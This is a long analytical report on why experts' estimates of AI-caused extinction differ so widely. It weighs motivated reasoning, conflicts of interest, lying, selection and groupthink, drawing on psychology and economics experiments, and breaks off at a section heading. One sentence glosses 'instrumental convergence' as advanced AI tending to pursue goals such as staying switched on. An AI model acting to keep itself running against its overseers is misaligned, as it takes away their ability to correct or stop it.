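# Motivated reasoning and conflicts of interest as explanations of low AI risk estimates

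## The estimates in dispute and the accusations about motive

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), a risk estimate is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss. Researchers and journalists also call it p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term began as half-joking shorthand among the rationalists, a loose online community interested in clear reasoning and AI. It reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and several eminent computer scientists began to warn publicly about where such systems might lead.

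Some experts put the probability near zero, while others put it at 10%, 25%, or almost 100%. In this report, a low estimate is well under 1% and a high estimate is about 10% or more. People on each side suspect the other's motives, and these suspicions now make up a good part of the argument.

### What the number refers to

A probability needs an event and a period, and experts are often vague about both. By "doom", some mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Even one person's estimate can depend on the definition. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who devised the method of training chatbots on human feedback, wrote in 2023 that he saw about a 50% chance of humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful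 AI. He gave about 20% for extinction, so either figure could be quoted as his "p(doom)".

Estimates also depend on the conditions they assume. In September 2026 Christiano put the probability of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reported that in November he spoke of something like a coin flip, but only if the laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes. The two estimates need not conflict, because the second assumes that nobody slows down, which he may think fairly unlikely.

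Nobody can check these estimates the way they can check a weather forecaster's. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, anyone can count whether it rained on about thirty of them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that expert predictions are mostly too vague to score, proposed tying each one to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is not a satisfactory way to test a forecast that all humans will die. Past cases can't supply a failure rate either, because no species is known to have built machines cleverer than itself.

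Survival up to the deadline is weak evidence about which estimate was better. Suppose one expert puts the probability of human extinction from AI in the next ten years at 0.01% and another puts it at 10%. The first considers survival almost certain, and the second gives it a 90% chance. Survival would therefore be only about 1.1 times as probable on the first view as on the second, so it would give neither expert much reason to change their mind. Extinction would be much stronger evidence, but nobody would be left to compare the estimates.

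Tetlock takes part in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters predict disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. Smaller losses do happen, so people can score those forecasts, and Harford thinks the results might help us judge the forecasts of larger ones. The same forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. To be consistent, their figure for extinction can't be higher, since extinction would include those deaths. But a good record on small accidents would not prove much about forecasts of extinction, because the experts' disagreement is over whether such accidents lead to extinction.

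### How far apart the experts are

Four people's figures mark out the range.

- Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives his estimate as "effectively zero". The usual number for him, from 2024, is under 0.01%, with the gloss that an asteroid is likelier to wipe us out. In October 2026 he said that extinction did not worry him at all, according to De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*.
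- Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who did much of the early work on neural networks and left Google in 2023, said in December 2024 that there was a 10–20% chance of AI driving humanity extinct within thirty years.
- Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. On 17 September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", as reported in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).
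- Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, stands at 99% in Field's account and at 99.99% in a list that Axios published in September 2026.

These four estimates answer different questions. Hinton named an event and a deadline. Amodei named neither. An interviewer had asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hated, and he answered 25%, giving the remaining 75% to things going "really, really well". That leaves no room for a middling future, so his 25% looks more like a rough division of the possibilities into good and bad than a considered chance of everyone dying. In Yampolskiy's case, the difference between 99% and 99.99% is substantial, because the lower number leaves humanity one chance in a hundred and the higher one chance in ten thousand.

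Estimates can also mislead when they cover different periods. In September 2026 a BBC interviewer asked Hinton about a one-in-ten chance of human extinction through AI in the next ten years, and he called that figure not unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The figure matches the low end of his earlier 10–20% range, but it covers ten years instead of thirty, so he was accepting a higher rate of risk. If the danger were the same every year (a simplification that Hinton didn't make), 10–20% over thirty years would mean between 0.35% and 0.75% a year, while 10% over ten years would mean slightly more than 1%.

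Hinton explained in 2024 that his 10–20% estimate also takes other people's opinions into account, and that his independent impression was above 50%. The experts therefore disagree more than their estimates suggest, because at least one of them had already adjusted his estimate towards his opponents' views.

Loose definitions probably don't account for the whole disagreement. Christiano's own figure changed by a factor of two and a half depending on the event he was estimating, while LeCun's number and the bottom of Hinton's range differ by a factor of at least a thousand. Neither Hinton nor LeCun claims precision. Hinton told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are just making a wild guess. LeCun also calls any estimate a wild guess, though he is confident enough to add that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

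### Why people ask who gains

Someone who knows little about a subject can still judge its experts by looking at who has been right before, what most of them think, or who is best qualified. A record of correct predictions isn't available here, for the reasons above. Qualifications don't help much either. Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for the work on which modern AI is based, but Hinton and Bengio think the danger is serious and LeCun does not.

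Such a split could also have causes unrelated to motive. People may have different ideas of what AI is, or may have read different things. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with AI safety research. Many had hardly heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. Unfamiliarity with the arguments could therefore explain low estimates without any influence from money or pride.

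Lack of exposure is a reasonable explanation, but it has some weaknesses. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied. The causation could also run the other way, since a researcher who already finds the danger silly has little reason to read about it. And lack of exposure is a poor explanation for LeCun, who has been arguing about the danger with Hinton in public for years.

When experts differ a hundredfold or a thousandfold and no outcome can settle the matter, outsiders ask who gains from each estimate. A stake here is anything a person gains or loses depending on which estimate others believe: money, a job, standing, funding or self-respect. Suspicion about stakes is not foolish in itself. Harford lists several uses of a forecast besides being right, including attention and reputation, and retells a story about the astrologer of King Louis XI of France. The king planned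 to have the astrologer killed, but first asked him to predict the date of his own death. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king, a forecast that served his own interests but was not evidence about the king's health.

### The two accusations

One accusation is that self-interest leads people to give low estimates. People who build AI, own shares in it or owe their careers to it stand to lose if the public comes to think that it might kill everyone. Governments could restrict their work, customers and investors could be scared off, and a field they take pride in would start to look reckless. Critics say these people therefore dismiss the danger, or never examine it as closely as they would a claim that suited them. When LeCun, then still at Meta, dismissed the threat as nonsense, a PC Gamer writer said this was the attitude to expect from a company with "so much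 skin in the AI game". The accusation doesn't depend on a financial motive, since professional identity or a dislike of being regulated by outsiders would have the same effect.

The opposite accusation is that self-interest inflates high estimates. A technology that could end humanity must be extraordinarily powerful, and power attracts investors, customers and recruits, which is the idea behind *AI might “kill us all.” That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026). Fear of extinction can also bring donations and grants to those who study it, and regulation that large companies may privately welcome if the cost of compliance ruins their smaller rivals. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules end up serving the firms they are meant to restrain. The investor Steve Eisman made this charge in September 2026, when he said that AI companies were "trying to manufacture a crisis that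 will create regulation" (Asianet Newsable, *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*).

Both accusations could be true, of different people or even of the same company at different times, but neither is direct evidence of how dangerous AI is.

Between 2018 and 2021, academics developed accusations about motive and aimed them at people who doubted AI risk. One of these academics was Yampolskiy, from whom Field takes the term "AI risk skepticism". In autumn 2023 leading researchers began to argue about motive, and the accusations were mostly aimed at people who warned of the risk. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, said that big technology companies were "lying" about some AI risks to shut out competitors, while LeCun thought some of their leaders were sincere but wrong, as VentureBeat reported. By 2026 the dispute also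 involved stock-market listings. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade and insisting that this was no marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team there, backed him in a post and put the odds of extinction within ten years at over 10%. Many people saw the post as either a blunder or "fear marketing" just before the company sold shares to the public, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

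In October Anthropic filed its prospectus, which named "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the hazards, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company was playing the danger down to sound like a normal business. In November Anthropic listed on Nasdaq and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Within two months, critics had accused the company of playing up the danger before the sale and playing it down in the prospectus. Perhaps it did both, for different audiences. But if a wish for money explains either statement equally well, it can't be used to predict which one a company will make.

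How much the accusations can show depends on several questions. Are the accusers alleging a lie, an honest judgement biased by self-interest, or only that people with certain opinions end up in certain jobs? Does a personal stake shift the judgement of experts in other fields, and by how much? What evidence is there that money, identity or dislike of regulation lowers estimates of AI risk, and that hype or the hope of funding raises them? Do the people with the most to lose give the lowest estimates, and do they change their minds when they change employers? If someone's motive were proven, how far should that move anyone else's estimate?

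## Conflict of interest, motivated reasoning, lying and selection: what the accusation can mean

Ng and LeCun both criticised people who warned of the danger, but Ng accused them of lying and LeCun of sincere error. A charge of self-interest against someone with a low estimate can also mean several things. The critic may mean that the expert stands to lose money, that the expert's wishes have biased their judgement, that the expert is lying, that the employer chose people who already held that opinion, or that people at the expert's workplace are reluctant to disagree. Each claim needs its own evidence, and some could be true of an expert who is honest and right.

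### Conflict of interest

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine and from the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. His *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), as quoted in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick 2003), describes a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". The primary interest is the purpose of the work, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The secondary interest is something else the professional might want, most obviously money. *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson 2009) also lists promotion, recognition, favours to friends and help for one's own students. Thompson thinks that rules concentrate on money because it is easier to count, and that it corrupts no more than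 the other interests.

For a risk estimate, the primary interest is getting the probability right, and the secondary interest is the expert's stake in what others believe. An Anthropic employee who owned shares when the company listed in November 2026, and who gave a public estimate that month, had a conflict of interest whatever her estimate was. Thompson holds that the conflict exists whether or not it sways anyone, because experience has shown such circumstances to be risky. If the shares did distort the estimate, he would call that a different and worse offence. Her conflict of interest therefore doesn't show that her estimate was wrong. It also doesn't show which way she might be biased, since a shareholder might fear that talk of extinction will frighten buyers or hope that it will impress them.

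Thompson grades conflicts of interest by how likely the secondary interest is to outweigh the primary one and how much harm would follow. The likelihood grows with the size of the gain (compared with normal income in the profession), the length and closeness of the relationship, and the professional's freedom of judgement. A scientist in charge of a study has much more room to favour a sponsor than a laboratory technician who follows a fixed procedure. Estimates of extinction risk are vulnerable to conflicts by this standard, because there is no accepted procedure for producing them and they depend almost entirely on the estimator's discretion.

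Experts who face this charge often reply that people should judge their arguments, not their finances. Thompson answers that many of the people affected can't judge the arguments, and that those who can may do so only after the damage is done. This is a good defence of rules about who may sit on a committee, but it gives much less help to someone who wants to know whether a particular scientist is mistaken, and Thompson doesn't claim otherwise. He holds that outsiders can rarely establish a professional's motives in a given case, so he wants rules that don't require them to try. A critic who infers "his estimate is too low" from "he has shares" needs a further premise about how shares affect estimates.

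### Motivated reasoning

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, gives the standard account of how a wish can affect a belief without any intention to deceive. It distinguishes people with an accuracy goal, who want the right answer, whatever it is, and use the methods that seem most appropriate, from people with a directional goal, who want a particular answer and use the methods most likely to produce it. In Kunda's account, people with directional goals still try to be rational. They search their memories for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, without noticing that the wish has influenced the search, and they accept that conclusion only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer.

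An engineer at an AI company might want her work to be harmless. When someone asks her about extinction, she remembers the thinking machines that researchers promised in the 1960s and the chatbot that couldn't count the letters in a word. She doesn't remember the three tasks she said no model would manage this year, which models now do. Everything she recalls is true and her case sounds reasonable, but if she had wanted the opposite conclusion, she could have made a reasonable case for that too.

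Kunda also sets a limit. People come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", and strong arguments often force them to accept what they dislike. Nobody can talk themselves into surviving a jump from a tower. But the limit is a loose one where the evidence is thin, and it allows small distortions that can add up. Suppose an expert starts at 1% and receives two pieces of evidence. One is three times as probable if AI is deadly as if it isn't, and the other is three times as probable if it isn't. They cancel, and an even-handed expert ends where she began, at 1%. Another expert counts the alarming piece at half strength, as 1.5 times as probable, and the reassuring piece in full. He ends at about 0.5%. After ten such pairs he is at about 0.001%, a thousandfold drop on evidence that was balanced throughout, and at no point has he done anything worse than be a bit hard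 on an unwelcome result. (The numbers are invented. They show that a small bias could produce gaps as large as those between real experts, which doesn't mean that it did.)

Sincerely wanting to be accurate may not remove this bias. According to Kunda, wanting to be accurate reduces bias only when people have a better method, know that it is better and can use it at will. Nobody has such a method for estimating the probability of human extinction.

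There is an old objection to all of this. In the 1970s psychologists pointed out that nearly every experiment on motivated reasoning had an explanation without motives: people find a conclusion plausible because it fits what they already believe. The same goes for AI. A researcher who has thought for thirty years that fears of intelligent machines are silly will find the next warning unconvincing, and would do so even if he had nothing to lose. The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, propose three marks by which to tell a motivated belief from a plain mistake:

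- The error changes direction when the advantage does. An athlete who needs a reason to train may put past wins down to luck, although in other circumstances the same athlete would overrate their talent.
- Cleverness doesn't protect against it. On neutral questions, people who score well on tests of reflection make fewer self-serving errors, but on charged ones such as gun control or climate change they make more.
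- Challenges provoke anger. Someone who merely reasons badly has no cause to resent new information.

The first mark is the useful one for AI, because stakes change and observers can see whether the estimates change with them. The second rules out a common defence, that a Turing Award winner is too intelligent to fool himself. The third seems weak in this dispute, because both camps have been calling each other dishonest for years, and an expert with sound reasons may get angry at that.

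People can deceive themselves by avoiding sources that may hold bad news, which Bénabou and Tirole call strategic ignorance. For example, many people at risk of Huntington's disease refuse a free and accurate test. Strategic ignorance is another possible reason why the least worried experts in Field's survey knew so little about AI safety research.

### Lying

Strategic misstatement means publicly giving an estimate because it is useful, without believing it. Unlike a motivated reasoner, who has only one estimate, a person who does this has one for the audience and another to act on. Ng accused the technology companies of strategic misstatement. If he was right, some people at those companies privately thought the risks were smaller than they said in public.

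The accusation of deliberate misstatement is the most serious and probably the easiest to make carelessly. A risk estimate that serves the speaker's interest is equally good evidence of self-deception, because people who sell something have a reason to believe in it. Bénabou and Tirole report a hypothesis from evolutionary biology that humans became able to deceive themselves because sincere speakers are more convincing. If so, the best salesman for a dangerous product would be one who thought it was safe. A speaker can also mislead without giving a false estimate, by mentioning the danger to one audience and not to another.

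### Selection, conformity and honest disagreement

Three further explanations can link jobs to opinions although no individual has bent the evidence to suit a wish.

Selection works through hiring and resignation. People who expect AI to kill everyone tend not to apply for jobs making it more powerful, while institutes that study catastrophic risk tend to attract people who already fear it. When Coxon left Anthropic with his warning, the average estimate among the remaining staff presumably fell a little, though none of them had changed their mind. In a team of ten where nine people say 1% and one says 50%, the average is 5.9%. If that last person leaves, the average falls to 1%. An outsider who saw only the two averages might wrongly conclude that the company had made its staff complacent.

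Colleagues can influence a researcher's risk estimate through conformity. The psychologist Irving Janis, who popularised the word "groupthink" in 1972, listed pressure on dissenters, self-censorship and an illusion of unanimity among its symptoms. At a laboratory whose leaders dismiss talk of extinction as science fiction, a worried researcher may keep quiet and eventually stop worrying. Conformity can also raise estimates. At Anthropic, where the chief executive and a leading safety researcher both give high estimates, a new recruit who thought the true figure was 0.01% might find it easier to say "maybe a few per cent".

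People can disagree honestly without having a motive or belonging to a particular group, because they have read different things and trust different people. Suppose two researchers agree that AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody intervenes. One is 90% confident that governments and companies will intervene successfully, so her estimate is 5%. The other is only 40% confident, so his is 30%. They could agree on every technical question and still give these different estimates. But differences in trust can't explain the widest gaps. Someone who started at 50% would have to be 99.98% sure of successful intervention to reach LeCun's 0.01%, so LeCun must also disagree with Hinton about the technology.

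### Three hard cases

Real people seldom fit one definition neatly. Consider a researcher who holds stock options in an AI company and puts extinction at 0.1%, but who published the same figure five years before she joined. She has a conflict of interest, since Thompson's definition depends only on her circumstances. The options can't have caused an estimate that came before them. More likely, she took the job partly because she thought the work was safe, which is selection. But five years of evidence have come in since her first estimate, much of it about systems far more capable than any that existed then, and the options may have stopped her from raising her estimate. To find out, one would have to compare her with people who started at 0.1% and never received options.

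The next case is a professor who owns no shares, takes no money from industry and has spent his life on the methods behind modern AI. If those methods threaten humanity, his career looks like a terrible mistake. He would have nothing to declare on a form that asks about payments, yet his secondary interest may be stronger than the researcher's. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) warns in its casebook that non-financial conflicts "permeate the culture of academic research". This is sensible, but it means the accusation applies to almost everyone. Hinton had devoted as much of his life to neural networks as LeCun had, and he concluded that they might kill us. A stake that both men share can't by itself explain why they disagree. The critic has to add that one of them felt it more or resisted it less, and then the explanation depends on facts about character that nobody has measured.

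The third case is an executive who tells investors that his company's AI is safe and tells lawmakers that AI could end civilisation. This looks like lying, and may be, but the statements conflict only if they concern the same event, period and conditions. "Safe" might refer to the product on sale this year, and "could end civilisation" to what rivals will build by 2035 if nobody regulates them. If he gave investors a risk estimate of 1% and lawmakers 20% in the same week, for the same event and period and on the same assumptions, the estimates contradict each other. Even then, he might have believed each one when he gave it. Kunda notes that people may be able to justify opposite conclusions on different occasions, depending on which goal is active, and an executive preparing for a shareholders' meeting has a different goal from one preparing for a hearing. Most people would find this hard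 to believe of an executive whose lawyers check both speeches, and they'd probably be right. But the contradiction alone proves only that at least one of the estimates was unreliable, without showing which.

### Why someone might choose to feel safe

Economists have tried to work out when a comforting belief is worth having. The best-known attempt, George Akerlof and William Dickens's *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982), is about workers in dangerous industries. Akerlof and Dickens assumed that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, that they have some control over their beliefs, if only by choosing what to read and think about, and that a belief, once chosen, tends to last.

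In the argument as FEE's *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996) summarizes it, a worker knowingly takes a dangerous job because it pays more. Fear then makes going to work each morning unpleasant. He can stay afraid, or he can persuade himself that the job is safe. Later, some safety equipment comes on the market. If he still knows the risk, he buys it, but if he has persuaded himself that the job is safe, he sees no reason to. Denial therefore spares him the fear but leaves him without the protection. Let *F* be the value to him of avoiding the fear, and *P* the value to him of the equipment minus its price. He is better off in denial if *F* is greater than *P*.

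Suppose a worker values avoiding fear at 5 and a precaution at 4. If he denies the danger, he avoids the fear but forgoes the precaution, which leaves him better off by 1. He has made no error of logic, even though he may lose a hand without the precaution.

Now suppose that a hundred workers share one risk, such as an explosion that would destroy the whole plant, and that each worker's caution removes only a hundredth of the danger that full caution would remove. The precaution that was worth 4 to a worker is now worth 0.04 to him, while fear is as unpleasant as before. Denial gains him 5 and loses him 0.04, so he is better off by 4.96. He loses so little because being realistic would hardly change what happens to him.

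The change matters most for people who are only moderately afraid. A worker whose fear is worth 3 would face the facts if the precaution protected him alone, because he would gain 4 in safety. When the risk is common to everyone, he denies it, because his own precaution would gain him only 0.04. If all one hundred workers do the same, each avoids 3 in fear but loses 4 in safety (100 × 0.04). Everyone ends up worse off by 1, though no single worker could have done better by facing the facts. Akerlof and Dickens thought that compulsory safety rules could help in such industries, since workers in denial won't protect themselves.

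Extinction is the extreme case of a shared risk. An ordinary researcher's caution barely changes the probability that AI will kill her, so on this model she gains more from peace of mind than from an accurate estimate. The same is true of a dentist or a bus driver, so the model gives no reason to expect lower estimates from AI researchers than from the public. To get that result, one has to add something that makes the truth more painful for insiders, such as guilt. The chief executive of a leading laboratory is an exception, since his precautions might alter the outcome. Denial would do him more harm, so on this model alone he should be more realistic than his staff.

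The same arithmetic applies to pessimism. If believing in doom gives someone a sense of purpose worth 5, and a mistaken belief harms them by 0.04, they have the same reason to be too pessimistic.

### How denial can spread through a group

Each worker's fear in the plant example stayed the same whatever the others did. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) dropped that assumption and asked what happens when colleagues' denial makes the actual situation worse.

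His model has a group working on a joint project over three dates. At the first, everybody sees the same news about the project, good or bad, and each person either accepts it or finds a way to forget it. At the second, each decides whether to go on working, and meanwhile lives with hope or dread about the result. At the third, the result arrives. A member's payoff from the project is

θ × [α × own work + (1 − α) × average work of the others]

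where θ is the project's value, positive after good news and lower after bad, and α is the share of a member's fate that depends on their own work. Bénabou's main result depends on whether θ falls below zero after bad news. If the project would still do some good, colleagues who carry on in blissful ignorance are doing the realist a favour. The news is then easier to bear, and denial limits itself. If θ is negative, their work does harm, and the realist has to watch it coming.

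This is easiest to see with invented numbers that satisfy his equations. A good project is worth 10 to each member if everyone works on it, and a bad one is worth −10. The project has an 80% chance of being good before any news arrives, and the news is bad. A tenth of each member's outcome depends on their own work and nine tenths on the others' work. Working lowers a member's payoff by 0.5. Each member's feelings while waiting are worth 0.12 times the outcome they expect.

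Suppose first that the colleagues accept it and stop. A member who also accepts it gets 0, since nothing happens. A lone denier who carries on loses 0.5 from the effort of the work and 1 from the harm he does himself, but gains 1.2 from hope, because he imagines the project is worth 10. His total is −0.3, so realism is better.

Suppose instead that the colleagues are in denial and carry on. The realist stops working but suffers harm of 9 from what they do, plus 1.08 in dread beforehand, for a total of −10.08. If he joins them in denial, he loses 0.5 to the work and suffers the full harm of 10, but he feels a modest hope worth 0.72 instead of dread. (The hope is modest because a person who habitually forgets bad news can't fully trust his own good mood. He falls back on the original 80%, which makes the project worth 6 on average.) His total is −9.78. Denial therefore leaves him 0.3 better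 off than realism, even though his work adds to the harm that everyone suffers, including him.

The same group, with the same facts, can therefore settle into realism or denial, and either state sustains itself. Bénabou calls this mechanism Mutually Assured Delusion. It differs from copying, because everyone in the model has seen the same news and learns nothing from colleagues. A manager's mistakes can cost workers their jobs, while a worker's mistakes hardly affect the manager, so workers have a strong reason to share the manager's outlook and the manager has little reason to share theirs. People who value their hope don't welcome someone who tries to remind them of the bad news, so Bénabou thinks organisations do well to protect dissenters in advance.

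AI development resembles the cases he considers most at risk. He lists new and complex technologies that are usually profitable and occasionally disastrous, groups whose members can't easily leave, and problems so large that one person can barely affect them, such as global warming. AI researchers can change employers more easily than most people, but they can't escape a risk to the whole planet by changing jobs. A researcher who thinks rival laboratories will carry on regardless is in the position of the realist among deniers, whose fate depends at least nine tenths on what the deniers do.

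One part of Bénabou's model fits badly, because its realists stop working, while Hubinger thinks the danger is serious and still does safety research at Anthropic. He can reply that such research lowers the risk, an option the model leaves out. People who can lower the risk find the truth less painful to face and denial less tempting. Bénabou also mentions that his equations could be reversed to describe a group that shares an exaggerated pessimism, though he considers this less common in practice.

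An outsider can't use either model to determine whether the news was bad in the first place. We would expect people in a laboratory to be cheerful whether they had all suppressed the danger or there was no danger.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when circumstances change. The table below gives those predictions for a low public estimate from someone whose job gives them a reason to want it low. The directions are reversed for a high estimate from someone whose job gives them a reason to want it high. Conflict of interest has no row because it describes a situation and leads to no prediction unless it is combined with one of the other explanations.

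Some of the tests are weaker than they look. An anonymous survey can reveal what a liar believes if they trust the anonymity, but a motivated reasoner will sincerely repeat their public estimate. A new job changes a person's information and friends as well as their financial stake. Someone who has defended a number in public for years may also keep defending it after they no longer have a financial stake, because people like to think they were right from the start. It is therefore hard to tell whether money influenced an estimate from whether the person changes it after resigning.

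| Explanation | Private statements | After leaving the job | Anonymous survey | Response to new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic misstatement | Higher than in public | Public estimate rises quickly, unless the new job rewards a low one too | Higher than in public | Private estimate moves normally; public one moves when that is useful |
| Motivated reasoning | Same as in public | Rises gradually if the stake has gone | Same as in public | Reassuring evidence counts for more than equally strong alarming evidence |
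| Selection | Same as in public | No change; the estimate was low before the job began | Same as in public | Moves evenly in both directions |
| Conformity in speech only | Higher, among trusted friends | Rises once the old colleagues no longer matter | Higher than in public | Public estimate follows the leaders and the majority |
| Shared denial (Bénabou) | Same as in public | Rises if the new colleagues are realists | Same as in public | The group passes over alarming news, and may later change its mind all at once |
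| Honest disagreement | Same as in public | No change, unless the new job brings new information | Same as in public | Moves evenly; people who see the same evidence draw closer, unless they trust different sources |

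## Whether a stake shifts expert judgement: experiments and other industries

A person's training, colleagues and reasons for choosing the job could all explain their opinion, and these usually accompany a stake in the question. Experimenters can isolate the effect of the stake by assigning it at random. If a coin toss decides who gains from a high answer and who gains from a low one, the two groups should start with similar knowledge and opinions, so a large difference between their answers must come from the stake.

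### A lawsuit with the sides drawn by lot

The best-known experiments of this kind use a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000. In 1993 the economist George Loewenstein and three colleagues gave 160 students the same facts and randomly assigned each to negotiate for the motorcyclist or the driver. Before negotiating, the students predicted what a judge would award. Those assigned to the motorcyclist predicted $38,953 on average and those assigned to the driver $24,426, as Chao, Robertson and Yokum (2018) report in *Crowd sourcing and data analytics*. The gap was wider when the students named a settlement that a neutral third party would consider fair ($37,028 against $19,318).

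Those figures don't show when the bias arises. To find out, Linda Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues changed the order of events in a 1995 version with 94 students. Some students learned their role before reading the file. Others read the file and gave their predictions, then learned their role just before negotiating. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, describes the precautions: everyone knew that the other side had the same file, nobody saw their opponent's prediction, and students earned a dollar if their prediction was within $5,000 of the judge's actual award.

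The gap between the two sides' predictions was smaller when students learned their role late, which is unsurprising, since they had no side to favour when they made their predictions. The negotiations are more informative, because by then both groups had a reason to see the case their own way. When students knew their role from the start, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it after forming a view of the case. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) gives the hypothesis behind the design, that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

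If that is right, it matters when an AI researcher acquired her stake. Someone who worked out her estimate as a student and later joined a company resembles the students who read the file first, but only for evidence that existed before she joined. She has read all later evidence while already having a stake.

The 1995 result has held up only in part. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Fewer pairs again settled when they knew their roles first, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect on settlement. They still judged the replication a success, partly because biased weighing of the legal arguments accounted for all of the effect they found. A reader could fairly be less generous, because the claim that this bias ruins negotiations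 looks weaker than it did in 1995, even though the claim that a role skews how people read a case looks secure.

The bias also appears quickly. Spamann (2024) randomly assigned law students to one side of a mock Supreme Court argument. After at most 40 minutes with the case, over 50% of the students who represented the petitioner (the party bringing the appeal) predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those on the other side.

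### People who have to persuade others

Experts who argue about AI in public are usually trying to persuade an audience rather than negotiate a settlement, and several experiments suggest that wanting to persuade others is enough to change what people believe themselves. In one, 688 people took an intelligence test, and some learned that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. This raised their confidence in their own scores by about six percentage points, according to *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), the experimenters' post on the Imperfect Cognitions blog. The experimenters measured confidence by letting people bet on their own performance, so exaggerating it would have cost them money.

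Commissions have a similar effect. In an experiment with 99 people, advisers who earned a commission for recommending a particular investment became 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. This resembles a company employee's situation more closely than the lawsuit does, because the advisers earned money from a particular product and then put that product in their own portfolios.

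The largest test outside the laboratory took place at student debating tournaments, where a draw decides which side each team must argue. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, covering 19 motions. After learning the motion and their side, debaters prepared for fifteen minutes without research, then answered questions just before they spoke. For example, debaters on a motion regretting free movement within the European Union estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents in a 2018 poll thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. They could win money by giving an accurate probability.

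Before the draw assigned debaters to sides, the two groups held the same beliefs on average. Fifteen minutes after it, each side rated facts that helped its own case as about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than its opponents did. Debaters also became about 6 points more confident that teams arguing their side in other rooms would win, which their own skill couldn't justify because the question excluded their own debate. They didn't reliably change how they divided money between charities, however, so the draw seems to have affected what they thought was true more than what they were willing to support.

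Hearing the other side for an hour didn't remove the bias. Debaters could name more of their opponents' arguments afterwards, so they had been listening. But the gap in factual beliefs only fell from about 7 points to 5, a change small enough to be chance, and the gap in confidence also remained. Most of the factual gap was still there the next day. Part of the explanation Schwardmann and colleagues offer is that people spend their preparation time collecting arguments for their own side and then fail to allow for having done so. An AI researcher who has spent ten years answering objections to her company's work could make the same mistake even if she didn't want to reach a particular conclusion.

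More experienced debaters showed about half the bias of the others in their factual beliefs, but just as much in their confidence, which is mixed evidence that expertise protects against motive. The bias also varied greatly with the subject, and was more than three times the average on a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism. Nobody can therefore infer from these tournaments how strongly a stake would affect beliefs about AI.

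The effect measured in debaters is much smaller than the disagreement about AI risk. At the online tournaments, debaters gave facts that helped the proposition an average probability of 60.5% if they had been randomly assigned to argue for it and 51.5% if they had been assigned to argue against it. In odds (the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't), that is about 1.5 to 1 against 1.1 to 1, a difference of a factor of about 1.4. The odds differ by a factor of about 1,100 between LeCun's 0.01% and the 10% at the bottom of Hinton's range. Closing that gap would take about nineteen shifts of the debaters' size, all in the same direction and multiplied together. A career lasts far longer than the debaters' fifteen minutes and may well produce that many shifts, but no experiment has followed anyone long enough to find out whether they accumulate.

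These effects were also about a fifth as large as the average in comparable laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that laboratory researchers pick topics on which people are easily swayed, and that journals prefer striking results. If so, critics who quote the laboratory figures in arguments about AI are probably overstating how much a motive affects judgement.

The tournaments also give critics a reason for caution, because the debaters assigned to the opposition were probably closer to the truth on average than the neutral adjudicators. The adjudicators rated the same facts 54.6% likely on average, between the two teams' estimates. But only about 47% of the answers across all the tournaments favoured the proposition, so the opposition's bias happened to push its debaters in the right direction.

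### Professionals

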